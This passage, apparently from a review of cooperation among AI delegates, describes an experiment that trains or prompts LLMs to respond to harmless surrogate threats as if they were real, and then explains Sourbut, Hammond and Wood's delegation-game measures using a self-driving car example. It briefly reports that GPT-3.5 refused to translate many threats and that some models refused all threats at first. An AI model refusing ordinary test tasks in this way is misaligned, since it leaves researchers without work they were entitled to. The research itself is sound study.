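- **Three steps.** The model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as a real one, and responds to the rewritten version in a new conversation.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, but with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

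The separate conversations prevent the model from knowing that the threat is harmless when it decides whether to give in.

The main measure compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the real one, using 20 answers per scenario. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step methods were nearly as good, and prompting was much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step methods also left responses to real threats almost unchanged.

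The three-step methods had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat, these methods changed the model's choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points and prompting by a little over 5, or more than 10 if the model could not reason before answering. Prompting also lowered some models' scores on general tests of ability, while the other methods had little or no effect.

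The experiment used models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced usable answers for only 55 scenarios. Some models refused all threats at first, while others gave in to pointless ones, so the researchers had to adjust the prompts before testing. More importantly, no opponent chose which threat to make. The experiment shows that developers can build the behaviour Bob needs, but not that Alice would believe in it or stop threatening him with advertisements.

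### Good delegates, bad results

Developers could also design delegates to find better outcomes together. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, proposed four measures to separate a delegate's service to its own principal from its ability to work with other delegates:

- **Individual alignment** compares the delegate's preferences with its principal's. After putting both on a common scale, it subtracts half the distance between them from 1, so identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0.
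- **Individual capability** is how close the delegate comes to its best possible response. If its options are worth between 0 and 10 to it and it gets 8, it scores 0.8.
- **Collective alignment** compares each delegate's preferences with those of an imaginary delegate that cares only about the group's total welfare.
- **Collective capability** is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible total the delegates manage to close. This definition applies to delegates with perfect individual capability, and the general version allows for mistakes.

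The paper's example of two self-driving cars shows why individual scores are not enough. Suppose each car's payoffs are exactly those of its passengers. Each car can take the motorway, worth 6, or the coast road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces the value for each by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road.

| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the coast road |
|---|---|---|
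| Car 1 takes the motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1 takes the coast road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars tossed a coin to decide which took the coast road, each passenger would get 4 on average. Both cars have perfect individual alignment and capability, but their collective capability is 0, and the coin toss would raise it to 1.

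The loss can be much larger. Sourbut and colleagues proved that two delegates with perfect individual scores can lose almost all the welfare available to their principals in a game's only equilibrium, even when collective alignment is close to perfect. If individual alignment, individual capability and collective capability are all perfect, the outcome is guaranteed to be one that no principal can improve on without hurting another, but it may not have the highest total welfare. For example, if one passenger cares ten times as much about the route as the other and the cars give them equal weight, the passenger who cares less may get the motorway.

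*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* ran experiments on randomly generated games, varying one of four measures at a time. Principals' welfare rose with each measure. In one example with small games, alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination was easy.

A manager with α = 0.7 is imperfectly aligned by Sourbut and colleagues' measures, although his owner chose his goals deliberately. Sourbut and colleagues did not study how principals respond to each other's choice of delegate. Making both managers perfectly aligned would raise the owners' profits, but each owner would still be tempted to offer a visible sales bonus. A regulator or an agreement between the principals could require minimum scores. Alignment would be easier to check than capability, because inspectors can compare preferences over whatever outcomes they observe. Inspectors judging capability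 would also need to know what the delegates could have achieved, so they would have to watch the delegates act both alone and together.
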